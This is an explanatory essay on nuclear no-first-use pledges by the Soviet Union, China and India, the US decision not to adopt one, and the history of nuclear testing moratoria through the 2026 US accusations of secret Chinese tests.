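A no-first-use pledge is a government's promise not to use nuclear weapons unless an enemy uses them first. The Soviet Union made one in 1982, and Russia dropped it in 1993. China has repeated its pledge since 1964, and India since 1998. No other nuclear-armed country has one today, according to IANS's *India offers to put no-first-use of nuclear weapons commitment into multilateral legal* (2026).

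The Japanese and German limits mostly restricted what a country could own or where it could send troops. A no-first-use pledge restricts only a future decision about whether to use nuclear weapons first, so a government can enlarge its arsenal without limit and still keep the pledge.

### What a rival can check

Inspectors cannot verify a no-first-use pledge by counting missiles, because missiles kept for retaliation could also be used to strike first. China has never used a nuclear weapon, but this is weak evidence that its pledge restrains it, because no state has used one since 1945, including those that reserve the right to go first. The real test would be a conventional war in which a state with a pledge was fighting for survival, and no such state has yet been in that position.

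Rivals therefore look at how a state arranges its forces.

| Feature | Why it fits the pledge | Why it doesn't prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads stored apart from missiles | A first strike takes time to prepare, and a rival might notice | Crews can join the two in a crisis |
| Forces that can survive an attack | Leaders can afford to wait and retaliate | The same forces could survive the reply to a first strike |
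| No launch on warning, meaning no plan to fire when sensors detect an attack but before it lands | A false alarm can't start a war | Outsiders can see radars and satellites but not launch procedures |

The first two features conflict in the case of submarines. A submarine is the hardest launcher to find, but it can retaliate only if its warheads are already on board.

A pledge is harder to believe the more absolute its wording is. Kristensen pointed out in *China Defense White Paper Describes Nuclear Escalation* that China's promise, taken literally, would forbid it to use nuclear weapons even if an invader were about to destroy the state, which he did not find credible.

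### The Soviet pledge and the East German files

Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko read out the Soviet pledge at the United Nations on 15 June 1982, in a message from Leonid Brezhnev. NATO was preparing to station new American missiles in Western Europe, huge crowds were protesting against them, and the pledge put pressure on Washington to match it. Moscow gave up little by making the pledge, because the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had far more tanks in central Europe than NATO did, so NATO was the side that planned to use nuclear weapons first if its defences collapsed. Western governments mostly dismissed the pledge as propaganda.

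East German records later gave them some support. When Germany reunified in 1990, the Bundeswehr inherited the East German army's files, including scripts for Warsaw Pact exercises in which Pact forces fired nuclear weapons early in an invasion of West Germany, sometimes while NATO was still fighting conventionally. Beatrice Heuser described the findings in *Warsaw Pact Military Doctrines in the 1970s and 1980s* (1993). The planners apparently kept rehearsing such strikes after 1982.

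This evidence isn't conclusive. Officers write exercises to train troops, and these exercises often assumed that NATO was about to use nuclear weapons itself. East German officers also had no access to the orders Soviet leaders would have given in a real war. But if those leaders had wanted the army to follow the pledge, we would expect planners to have rewritten the exercises, and they don't seem to have done so.

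A false alarm in September 1983 exposed a different weakness in the Soviet pledge. Soviet satellites appeared to detect five incoming American missiles, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the warning was false. If his superiors had fired in response to it, the Soviet Union would have started a nuclear war while believing that it was keeping its pledge.

Russia abandoned the pledge in November 1993, when President Boris Yeltsin approved a new military doctrine. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, the army was short of money and recruits, and the Gulf War had shown how far American conventional weapons had advanced. Russia now had the weaker conventional forces, so it adopted NATO's old argument that nuclear weapons could compensate. Because the pledge had only been a leader's statement, Yeltsin could end it without a vote. Russia kept a narrower version with China. The two countries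 promised in 1994 not to use nuclear weapons first against each other, and repeated the promise in a 2001 treaty.

From 2010, Russia said it might answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons only if the attack endangered the existence of the state. In November 2024, in the third year of full-scale war in Ukraine, Vladimir Putin approved a new doctrine with a lower threshold. It allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. It also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack, a description that fits Ukraine and its Western suppliers. When Putin approved it, Ukrainian troops had held part of Russia's Kursk region for three months, and Russia had not used a nuclear weapon. A stated threshold for nuclear use is therefore also a poor guide to what a government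 will do.

### China's pledge, 1964–2026

China announced its pledge on 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test. Its leaders wanted the bomb to keep the superpowers from blackmailing them, and a handful of warheads could do that by threatening retaliation. China initially gave up almost nothing by making the pledge, because using those warheads first against either superpower would have been suicidal.

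The Soviet Union was the first rising threat China faced after making its pledge. Zhang (2026), in *China’s Nuclear Buildup*, recounts that after border clashes in 1969, China rushed a warhead into production before its proof test. The military also proposed tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons for the battlefield, to deter a Soviet invasion. That proposal was hard to reconcile with the pledge, because the Soviet army could have invaded without using nuclear weapons. China tested a neutron bomb, designed to kill troops with radiation, in 1988 but never deployed it, according to Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture*. Deploying it would have strained the pledge, although relations with Moscow were already improving by then.

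In April 2013 China published a defence white paper that left out its no-first-use pledge. James Acton, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, saw other signs of a change. Xi Jinping had not mentioned the pledge in a speech to the missile forces the previous December, and official wording had changed from "is adhering" to "has adhered". Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese general, replied that the paper covered only the uses of the armed forces and so had no reason to restate nuclear policy. She added that it still described the missile force's job as deterring and responding to nuclear attacks.

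Yao's explanation has held up well. The 2015 white paper was also limited to one theme, but it included the pledge. Zhao (2015), in *Strategic Warning and China's Nuclear Posture*, thought this should end the argument and drew attention instead to a new phrase about improving "strategic early warning". Cheng reasonably points out that Chinese officials now know how foreigners interpret omissions of the pledge, so another omission would probably be deliberate.

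The fullest recent statement is a white paper on arms control from 27 November 2025, China's first on the subject in twenty years. In it the government repeated the pledge, said it kept its forces "at the minimum level required for national security", and denied ever joining an arms race. It also called on the other four officially recognised nuclear powers to agree not to use nuclear weapons first. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, notes that the government did not acknowledge the build-up. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control*, sees a tacit acknowledgement in the white paper's list of improvements, which includes early warning, rapid response and the ability to get past missile defences.

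China Military Online's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable* (2026) reports that a defence ministry spokesman restated the pledge in June 2026. China has therefore stood by the pledge in words for 62 years, even though the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, could end it without anyone else's approval.

### The growth of the arsenal

China's nuclear forces have changed much more than its stated policy. The table combines figures from Zhang, Liang, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' annual survey (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*) and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*).

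| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Warheads in 2019 | About 290 |
| Warheads in January 2026 | About 620 |
| Warheads on launchers in peacetime | Perhaps up to 34 |
| New silos for long-range missiles since 2020 | About 350, of which 320 are in three desert fields |
| Desert silos loaded with missiles | More than 100, according to the Pentagon |
| Pentagon projection for 2030 | More than 1,000 warheads |

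These figures are less independent than they look. Kristensen and his colleagues can match the Pentagon's count of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to the new silos. They found no widespread loading of missiles into those silos in commercial satellite images, though loading could have happened between images. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts the number of loaded missiles in the hundreds, well above the Pentagon's minimum.

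American projections have been wrong before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, a level it still hasn't reached. The Pentagon reported slower production in 2025. By SIPRI's estimates, 1,000 warheads would be only about a quarter of either the American or the Russian stockpile.

None of this breaks the no-first-use pledge. It does test China's separate assurance that it keeps only a minimum force, but no Chinese government has said how many warheads the minimum is. That minimum can grow with the threat, as can the "minimum necessary" force that Japanese cabinets have interpreted Article 9 to allow.

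### Launch on warning

The Pentagon believes that China is moving towards launching on warning, which Chinese officers call "early warning counterstrike". China has built large radars that can track missiles, and the Pentagon estimated that it had about five early-warning satellites by early 2025. In September 2023 and December 2024, China fired several long-range missiles in quick succession. The solid-fuelled missiles in the new silos can launch quickly, which matters because an enemy knows where the silos are.

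The 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, written by scholars at China's Academy of Military Science, says that China could fire once it was certain that enemy nuclear missiles were on their way. The 2020 edition omits that passage but calls for a high state of alert. In a 2021 exercise, instructors told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of evacuating. Chinese reports did not say whether the unit's missiles were nuclear.

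Kristensen and his colleagues think this evidence does not prove a new policy. Early warning also lets a commander move mobile launchers out of danger, and it could support a future missile defence. Fast launches would also be useful after China had absorbed an attack. In a report to other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 2026, China said its forces stay at a "moderate" level of alert until a nuclear threat appears.

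Launching on warning would break the pledge only if it counts as first use. The 2013 text treats it as compatible with the pledge, because the enemy has already launched. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, took the opposite position in 2019 and urged all nuclear powers to give up the practice. If China now adopts launch on warning and calls it retaliation, it will have narrowed its pledge by redefining "first use", because it traditionally expected to absorb an attack and retaliate later. Foreign analysts believed the delay could last days.

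The danger is a mistaken launch. Zhao estimated that a missile from the United States would take 20 to 30 minutes to arrive, leaving Chinese leaders at most 15 minutes to decide whether to launch their own. They might not know whether the incoming warheads were nuclear, or whether they were aimed at nuclear missiles or at something nearby. If they mistook a conventional attack for a nuclear one and launched nuclear missiles in response, they would be using nuclear weapons first.

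### Protecting a second strike or preparing a first

Zhang attributes the build-up to a change of adversary. China built its force in the 1980s to reach Soviet cities, considered it sufficient, and stopped producing material for more bombs. Hardly any of those weapons could reach the United States, which was then almost an ally. After 2011 Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main opponent, and its precise weapons and missile defences threatened to leave China unable to retaliate. In Zhang's account, Xi's government decided the size of the new force during the military reforms of 2015–16, and the force's purpose is still to be able to strike back.

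Such a force would need to grow, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an attacker can destroy 90 per cent of China's long-range missiles on the ground and shoot down 20 of those that China fires in reply. If China starts with 100 missiles, 10 survive and none gets through, whereas starting with 400 would leave 40, of which 20 would get through. These figures are invented, but any Chinese planner who takes American defences seriously will make a similar calculation.

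American officials have been more suspicious. In 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, who commanded US nuclear forces, called the expansion a "strategic breakout" and said he could drive a truck through China's no-first-use policy. The air force secretary, Frank Kendall, suggested that the new missiles gave China a de facto first-strike capability. Kristensen rightly replied that one could say this of any nuclear power. An attempt to disarm the United States would fail because American submarines would survive it.

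A better argument for suspicion is the possibility of limited nuclear use in a war over Taiwan. The Pentagon thinks China is probably developing weapons with yields below 10 kilotons, less than the Hiroshima bomb. It also thinks Chinese leaders would consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat over Taiwan gravely endangered Communist Party rule. That option was nearly suicidal when China's arsenal was small. Song Minghang, a Chinese master's student whom Cheng cites, argued in 2022 that China should keep its pledge partly because American defences would stop nearly all its missiles, but that argument weakens as China adds more.

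Some in China appear interested in loosening the promise. A Chinese military text from 2004 lists conventional attacks, such as strikes on nuclear plants or major cities, that might justify threatening nuclear use. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists thinks the list may have been a bluff to deter such attacks. Some officials have told foreigners privately that they would treat a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces as a nuclear one. That would be a large exception, since the United States might well bomb missile bases in a war without knowing which missiles there were nuclear.

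Cheng listed signs that should appear if China were preparing to drop the pledge. She found more warheads mounted on missiles and higher alert levels. But she found no exercises that began with Chinese first use, no recent official papers that omitted the pledge, and no growth in the number of writers who want to abandon it. Missile crews train in simulated radioactive contamination, as if an enemy had already struck. Pan Zhenqiang, another retired general, described opponents of the pledge as a minority. The pledge's defenders also cite Russia, which dropped its pledge in 1993 and still could not stop NATO from expanding.

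The second-strike explanation fits this evidence better, especially the emphasis on survival. China's stronger conventional forces also give it less reason to use nuclear weapons first. But the purpose of the build-up may matter less than its effect, because a force that can survive an American attack also makes first use less dangerous for any leader tempted by it. In a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Zhao (2024) asked whether China still holds to its traditionally limited goals. In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao (2026) attributed the tension between China and the United States more to widening gaps in perception than to deliberate design.

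### India's exception

India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee soon promised not to use them first. In August 1999 an advisory board published a draft doctrine under which India would not "initiate a nuclear strike" but would answer one with punishing force. The draft mentioned no exception for attacks with other weapons.

On 4 January 2003 a cabinet committee adopted an official version of India's nuclear doctrine. It kept the no-first-use pledge and promised "massive" retaliation for a nuclear attack on India or on Indian forces anywhere, but it also kept the option of nuclear retaliation for a major attack with biological or chemical weapons. India and Pakistan had spent much of 2002 with their armies massed on the border, after gunmen attacked the Indian parliament, and the United States was making similar threats against users of chemical and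 biological weapons. The exception narrowed the pledge by allowing India to use nuclear weapons against an enemy that had used none.

Ministers have since raised doubts about the pledge without changing its text. In November 2016 Defence Minister Manohar Parrikar asked why India should bind itself, and his ministry said this was his personal opinion. In August 2019, less than two weeks after India revoked the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir, Defence Minister Rajnath Singh said that the policy had been no first use so far and that the future would depend on circumstances. Such remarks could be a way to worry Pakistan without the diplomatic damage a new doctrine would cause.

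Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser, went further in his 2016 book *Choices*, where he could imagine India striking first if it were certain that a nuclear-armed enemy was about to launch. In *India's Counterforce Temptations* (2019), Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang argued that India was acquiring the sensors and accurate missiles needed to destroy Pakistan's nuclear weapons before Pakistan could fire them. As with China, the same equipment would help India retaliate.

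The May 2025 conflict with Pakistan tested India's pledge. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, and the fighting lasted four days. According to SIPRI, India hit air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, though both governments also took steps to avoid escalation. India used only conventional weapons, so it kept its pledge. But Pakistan has never promised to refrain from first use. Attacks on such bases could make it fear losing its nuclear forces and fire them early, and India's pledge does not reduce that risk.

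Indian leaders have since spoken more forcefully about Pakistan's nuclear weapons than about India's own. Singh said in September 2026 that India would no longer tolerate nuclear threats, according to Moneycontrol's Hindi edition. The next month Manish Tewari, an opposition member of parliament representing India at the United Nations, reaffirmed no first use and offered to make it a multilateral legal commitment. IANS's quotations from him don't mention the 2003 exception, which other governments would surely ask about before signing.

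India's nuclear forces are also becoming readier. SIPRI estimates that India now has about 190 warheads and, for the first time, counts 12 of them as deployed (Outlook Business (2026)). Those 12 are on a missile submarine, according to ThePrint's *Small spike in India nuclear stockpile* (2026). Deploying them at sea makes retaliation more certain, but India can no longer cite the separate storage of its warheads and missiles as a sign that it isn't ready to strike first.

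India has found its pledge fairly easy to keep against Pakistan, because its conventional forces are larger and nuclear war is the main threat to that advantage. The pledge is harder to keep against China, because India is the weaker side. Yet India made no formal change to it after Indian and Chinese soldiers fought hand to hand on their disputed border in June 2020. This is modest evidence that the policy depends on more than the conventional balance.

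### Why the United States declined

During the Cold War the United States relied on the threat of using nuclear weapons first to protect West Germany from a larger Soviet army. In the spring of 1982, four former American officials, including the former defence secretary Robert McNamara, proposed in *Foreign Affairs* that NATO strengthen its conventional forces and move towards no first use. Four West Germans replied in the next issue that this would make a conventional war more likely. Such a war would have devastated their country even without nuclear weapons.

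Allies still objected to an American no-first-use pledge after the Soviet threat disappeared. When Barack Obama considered one in 2016, his defence, state and energy secretaries reportedly advised against it, and officials from Japan, South Korea and several European allies were uneasy. Japan's view was particularly important because it depended on American nuclear protection. Joe Biden had supported a related policy of declaring that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons was to deter or answer nuclear attacks, and allies lobbied against that as well. His administration rejected both policies in its 2022 nuclear review, saying they carried an "unacceptable level of risk" given rivals' non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic damage to the United States or its allies.

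Opponents of an American no-first-use pledge argue that if China or Russia believed it, they would have less to fear from starting a conventional war. If they did not believe it, opponents say, the United States would have alarmed its allies for nothing, and some of them might build their own nuclear weapons. Supporters answer that American conventional forces are strong enough to provide most of the deterrence, and that first use against Russia or China would invite a catastrophic reply, so the threat is already barely credible. They also think a pledge would reassure a rival that might otherwise fire early for fear of losing its weapons.

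The supporters' last point depends on rivals believing the pledge, and the Soviet and Chinese records are discouraging. The allies' objection depends less on what rivals believe, because a Japanese or Polish government could lose confidence in American protection as soon as it read the announcement. Much of the harm to the United States would therefore come immediately, while the benefit would come slowly, if at all.

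### Whether anyone believes the pledges

Caitlin Talmadge, Lisa Michelini and Vipin Narang found in *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (2024) that rivals believed the Soviet, Chinese and Indian pledges only if relations were already fairly good or the state making the pledge could not strike them first. American officials worried little about whether China would keep its promise while its missiles could barely reach the United States, but became sceptical as the arsenal grew. Pakistani officials have never trusted India's pledge. The study rests on a handful of historical cases, but its results are consistent with Quek's experimental finding that a pledge is no more credible than no pledge if leaders would face little political penalty for breaking it.

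One American survey experiment suggests that voters might not punish a leader for using nuclear weapons first, which would remove one reason to keep a no-first-use pledge. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war that Iran had started with a conventional attack on an American ship. The president could continue a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. About 56 per cent preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 per cent when it would kill two million.

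The respondents weren't judging a broken promise, because the United States has never pledged no first use. People also take a survey less seriously than a real war, and some might have answered differently if their government had repeated such a pledge for decades. But in this scenario, the responses gave the president little reason to expect public punishment for using nuclear weapons first. In China, where voters cannot remove the leader, the domestic penalty would probably be even smaller.

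## Moratoria on nuclear testing

A moratorium on nuclear testing requires a government to give something up every year, because weapons designers nearly always have something they want to test, whereas a no-first-use pledge restricts a government only in a war that may never come. A moratorium is also easier to verify, at least for large explosions, which seismometers can detect thousands of kilometres away.

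| Period | Who stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| November 1958 to September 1961 | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | The Soviet Union resumed during the Berlin crisis |
| August 1985 to February 1987 | The Soviet Union alone | It resumed after the United States refused to join |
| Since the early 1990s | The five recognised nuclear powers by 1996, then India and Pakistan from 1998 | Still in force, though Washington accuses Russia and China of small secret tests |

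### The halt of 1958–1961

The first halt grew out of public alarm about radioactive fallout. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop and urged the United States and Britain to do the same. They kept testing that summer, and the Soviet Union resumed in September. By then President Dwight Eisenhower had offered to stop for a year if the Soviet Union did too, starting on 31 October, when test-ban negotiations were due to open. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November. Eisenhower said this freed the United States from its offer, but he kept to it, and all three countries then stopped.

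The testing moratorium rested on separate promises by each government, with no signed agreement, and by August 1959 the conditions no longer matched. The United States would refrain from testing until the end of the year, Britain as long as the talks were useful, and the Soviet Union unless the Western powers resumed. On 29 December, with negotiators deadlocked over how to detect underground explosions, Eisenhower announced that the United States would be "free to resume" testing from the new year, and promised only to give notice first. The United States continued to observe the moratorium, but it had dropped its promise twenty months before any of the three governments resumed testing.

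France, which had not promised to stop testing, exploded its first nuclear bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960 and tested three more by April 1961. The Soviet government complained that the French tests benefited NATO. At the end of August 1961, about two weeks after construction of the Berlin Wall began, it announced that it would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September.

The Soviet Union had promised not to resume testing unless the "Western powers" tested, so whether it broke its promise depends on whether France counted as one of them. Moscow waited eighteen months after the first French test before resuming its own, which makes the French testing look more like an excuse than a cause. The confrontation over Berlin and the military's wish to test new designs better explain the timing.

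The three countries returned to testing at different speeds. The Soviet Union carried out more than fifty tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, at about 50 megatons. President John F. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September 1961, and the first took place ten days later, but the United States did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. Britain resumed with an underground test in Nevada in March 1962.

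A test series as large as the Soviet one takes months to prepare. Andrei Sakharov, then a leading Soviet weapons designer, recalled that Nikita Khrushchev told the scientists of his decision to resume testing in July, while Soviet diplomats were still negotiating. Design work had continued during the halt, so laboratories had accumulated ideas to try, and the side that prepared in secret stood to gain most from breaking the moratorium first. In March 1962 Kennedy said that Americans had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He added that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for experiments that might never happen.

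Preparations alone don't prove that a government intends to break its word. The United States must have had a tunnel ready too, since it probably couldn't have dug one in ten days. During the moratorium, from January 1960, the Los Alamos laboratory also secretly conducted about 35 "hydronuclear" experiments, in which chemical explosives squeezed nuclear material just enough to start a brief chain reaction. The largest nuclear release equalled less than half a pound of TNT, and Eisenhower's government did not count the experiments as nuclear tests. The United States now accuses Russia of breaking its own moratorium with experiments of this kind.

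### The Soviet halt that Washington did not match

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet testing on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He promised to refrain until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States joined him. Ronald Reagan's administration refused. It said that the Soviet Union had just completed a busy series of tests, that a comprehensive ban could not be verified, and that the United States needed to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. Instead, it invited Soviet experts to Nevada to measure an American explosion.

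Gorbachev extended the halt several times, even though the United States conducted more than twenty tests while it lasted. In 1986 he let a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, install seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. This weakened the argument that a test ban could not be verified, but it did not change Reagan's policy. In December the Soviet government said it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. That test came on 3 February, and the Soviet Union tested on the 26th.

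The Soviet Union ended its testing halt while relations with Washington were improving, so a growing threat does not explain the decision. Every month of the halt, it went without test data while the United States collected more, and each extension brought less political benefit. Gorbachev announced the condition for ending the halt before he ended it, which made his next promise easier to believe than if he had resumed testing without warning.

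### The 1990s and the treaty that never entered into force

The current halt began as the Soviet Union was breaking up. Protesters in Kazakhstan had forced the closure of the test site there, and in October 1991 Gorbachev announced a one-year moratorium. The last Soviet test was a year earlier, on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (2025), American campaigners then persuaded members of Congress from both parties to propose a matching halt. President George H. W. Bush objected strongly, but he signed the measure in October 1992 because Congress had attached it to a larger spending bill. He vowed to reverse it the next year, but lost the election a month after signing.

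The law suspended testing for nine months and allowed a small number of further tests, but President Bill Clinton conducted none. From 30 September 1996 it banned underground tests "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", in which case the ban ends. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) notes that several states have tested since then. Read literally, the law stopped banning American tests when India tested in May 1998. The United States had made its restraint conditional on that of its competitors, but it continued to refrain from testing after they tested. Since then its moratorium has rested on presidential policy, which a president can reverse without Congress having to repeal a law.

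France and China were slower to stop. France declared a moratorium in 1992, but President Jacques Chirac resumed testing in 1995 and conducted six tests before ending the series early, amid protests around the world. France used the tests partly to gather data for the computer simulations that would replace testing. China kept testing until July 1996 and declared its own moratorium the next day.

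That September the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature. It bans all nuclear explosions but takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. The Congressional Research Service reports that 35 of them had done so by December 2025. India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed, and China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified. A 179th state has since ratified the treaty, according to Kommersant (2026), but further ratifications by states outside the 44 do not bring it closer to taking effect.

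The United States Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, when ratification needed 67 in favour. Opponents doubted that monitors could catch cheating and that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without testing. Clinton's successors still continued the moratorium. Continuing it was easier than ratifying the treaty because a president can end a moratorium quickly if it becomes a burden, while leaving a treaty requires notice and a justification.

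Russia ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, during the war in Ukraine. Officials said this put Russia on an equal footing with the United States, which signed the treaty but never ratified it. Russia remained a signatory and promised not to test as long as the United States did not. This promise fits the description of existing moratoria in Weitz's *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations* as unilateral but reciprocal. *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026) says that signatories still have a legal duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The withdrawal gave Russia no new test data, but it removed one obstacle to testing later, so it looks like a hedge.

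### How simulation replaced explosions

A modern nuclear weapon has two stages. In the first, called the primary, chemical explosives squeeze plutonium until it sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Its energy sets off the second stage. Designers used to explode weapons underground to test whether they worked. Since 1993 the United States has relied on "stockpile stewardship", a programme that combines computer models, laboratory experiments and regular inspection of old warheads.

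Some of these experiments still use plutonium and chemical explosives, in tunnels beneath the Nevada desert. They are "subcritical", which means that any chain reaction dies out because each splitting atom causes, on average, fewer than one other to split. If that average is $k$, one split leads to $k^n$ splits in the $n$th generation. When $k$ is 0.9, the hundredth generation contains practically none, and the whole chain adds up to about ten splits. When $k$ is 1.1, the hundredth generation contains almost 14,000, and the number keeps growing. The experiments show how plutonium behaves under pressure, and scientists combine the results with records of past explosions to predict how an ageing warhead would perform.

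The United States announced 34 subcritical experiments between the start of its moratorium and May 2024, and it plans to reach three a year by the end of the decade. Michigan Public (2026) reports that China and Russia probably have similar programmes.

Stewardship greatly reduced what the United States would gain by testing. It also gave the weapons laboratories money and interesting work, which made them less likely to lobby for tests. In 1995 the laboratories had asked for a test ban that allowed blasts of somewhat less than a kiloton, and the Defense Department had favoured a limit of 500 tons, but Clinton chose a limit of zero. To reassure them, he promised to consider leaving the treaty if officials could no longer vouch for an essential weapon. In every annual review since, officials have vouched for the weapons without calling for a test.

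Simulation helps most when a country has plenty of data from past tests. The United States carried out 1,030 tests and the Soviet Union 715, but China only 45, so China would learn more from resuming than either of the others. If China's moratorium has held, it is therefore stronger evidence of restraint than the American one.

The United States has also kept the ability to resume testing, though not quickly. In 1993 Clinton ordered that it be able to test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential decision, and that remains the goal. The Arms Control Association estimates that a simple demonstration explosion would take at least 18 months, and that one yielding useful data could take 36 months or more, at a cost of several hundred million dollars. Safety and environmental rules account for more of the delay than engineering does, although a president could waive them in an emergency. In 1961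 the United States needed ten days to resume testing. A rival watching Nevada would now probably have plenty of warning of a full-scale test, which makes a surprise like Khrushchev's much harder.

### What counts as a test

The treaty prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" without defining either. The United States, Britain and France apply a zero-yield standard, which forbids any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, but allows subcritical experiments. The term "zero-yield" is slightly misleading, because even a subcritical experiment releases a trace of nuclear energy.

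Rusten maintains that the treaty's negotiators agreed on this reading. The Arms Control Association cites a 2017 article in which the head of the treaty's organisation and Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, wrote that the ban applied "whatever the yield". But in the 1990s Viktor Mikhaylov, who ran Russia's nuclear weapons programme, argued that the treaty allowed hydronuclear experiments. In *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, Schneider (2026) thinks that Russia counts an explosion as a test only if it releases energy equivalent to at least a ton of TNT. According to the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, neither Russia nor China has said what its moratorium forbids.

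Even the words "whatever the yield" leave room for argument, because a government could claim that a hydronuclear experiment isn't a nuclear explosion. Most of the blast comes from the chemical explosives, as it did at Los Alamos. If Russian scientists ran an experiment with a nuclear release equal to one kilogram of TNT, Washington could call it a violation and Moscow could say it had kept its promise, without either lying about the facts. Ryabkov publicly accepted in his article that no yield was too small to count, so if Russia does run such experiments, it appears to have narrowed its promise.

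The smallest tests are also the least useful. The table is simplified from a 2002 National Academy of Sciences table, which the Arms Control Association reprints.

| Nuclear yield | What an experienced nuclear state could learn | Could it stay hidden? |
|---|---|---|
| Subcritical | How plutonium and explosives behave | The treaty allows it |
| Under 0.1 ton | Whether a warhead is safe in an accident, and whether some very small weapons would work | Probably |
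| 0.1 to 10 tons | Whether a simple weapon of around 100 tons would work | Probably |
| 10 tons to 1–2 kilotons | Whether a compact weapon works, and part of what is needed for a new primary | In some circumstances |
| 1–2 to 20 kilotons | Whether some complete primaries and small thermonuclear weapons work | Unlikely |
| Over 20 kilotons | Whether new thermonuclear designs work | No |

### The accusations against Russia and China

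In May 2019 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was "probably" not keeping to the zero-yield standard. When a reporter asked whether Russia was actually carrying out tests above zero yield, he answered that it had the capability. That August the State Department said that Russia had conducted such tests, but it has published no dates, measurements or images to support this. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called the accusation "a crude provocation". The State Department was vaguer about China at first, raising concerns about secrecy and about steel chambers that can contain small explosions.

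On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, made a much more serious accusation against China, telling the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that it had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had prepared others with yields of hundreds of tons. He said the Chinese military had hidden the tests because it knew they violated China's commitments. On 17 February his colleague Christopher Yeaw added that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75, which he said was almost certainly a single explosion.

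Robert Floyd, head of the treaty's monitoring organisation, said that its stations had recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart. The network can reliably identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more, but these events were far smaller, and Floyd said the data could not establish their cause. Rusten notes that they were more than 100 kilometres from the northern edge of China's test site at Lop Nur, though such weak signals are hard to locate precisely. A CSIS study of satellite images found no unusual activity at the site, according to Tandon (2026), in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*.

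The argument depends on "decoupling", which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. Without decoupling, an underground explosion of the recorded magnitude would have yielded about 10 tons by Yeaw's estimate, or 20 by the Hoover Institution's. Yeaw said that decoupling could weaken the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, or more, so a muffled bomb of 200 to 800 tons could have produced the same signal. That is consistent with DiNanno's claim, but the signal is weak evidence for it because a much smaller explosion could also have produced it. Schneider suggests that the two events might have been two nuclear tests, which is hard to reconcile with Yeaw's single explosion.

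American officials may have better evidence. Cohen and Atwood report in *US intelligence agencies tie Chinese explosive test to push* that intelligence agencies link the event to work on a new generation of Chinese weapons. Outsiders can't judge evidence the government has not released, and some of the officials making the accusation also want the United States to test. On the public evidence, a secret Chinese test is possible but unproven.

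China calls the accusation groundless and says Washington is inventing an excuse to resume testing. Its foreign ministry also asked the United States to renew the five nuclear powers' commitment to a moratorium, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026). Unlike Russia's alleged experiments, a test with a yield of hundreds of tons would break the moratorium under any definition a government has put forward. If China did hide such a test, it must have expected open testing to harm its interests. The moratorium would have failed to stop the test but would still have limited its size, since a larger blast is harder to hide.

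### Testing "on an equal basis"

On 30 October 2025, shortly before meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea, President Donald Trump wrote on social media that he had ordered the military to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because other countries were doing so. He did not say what kind of tests he meant. Three days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, whose department runs the test site, said the tests would not be nuclear explosions. In an interview broadcast the same day, Trump said that Russia and China were secretly testing and that the United States would do the same.

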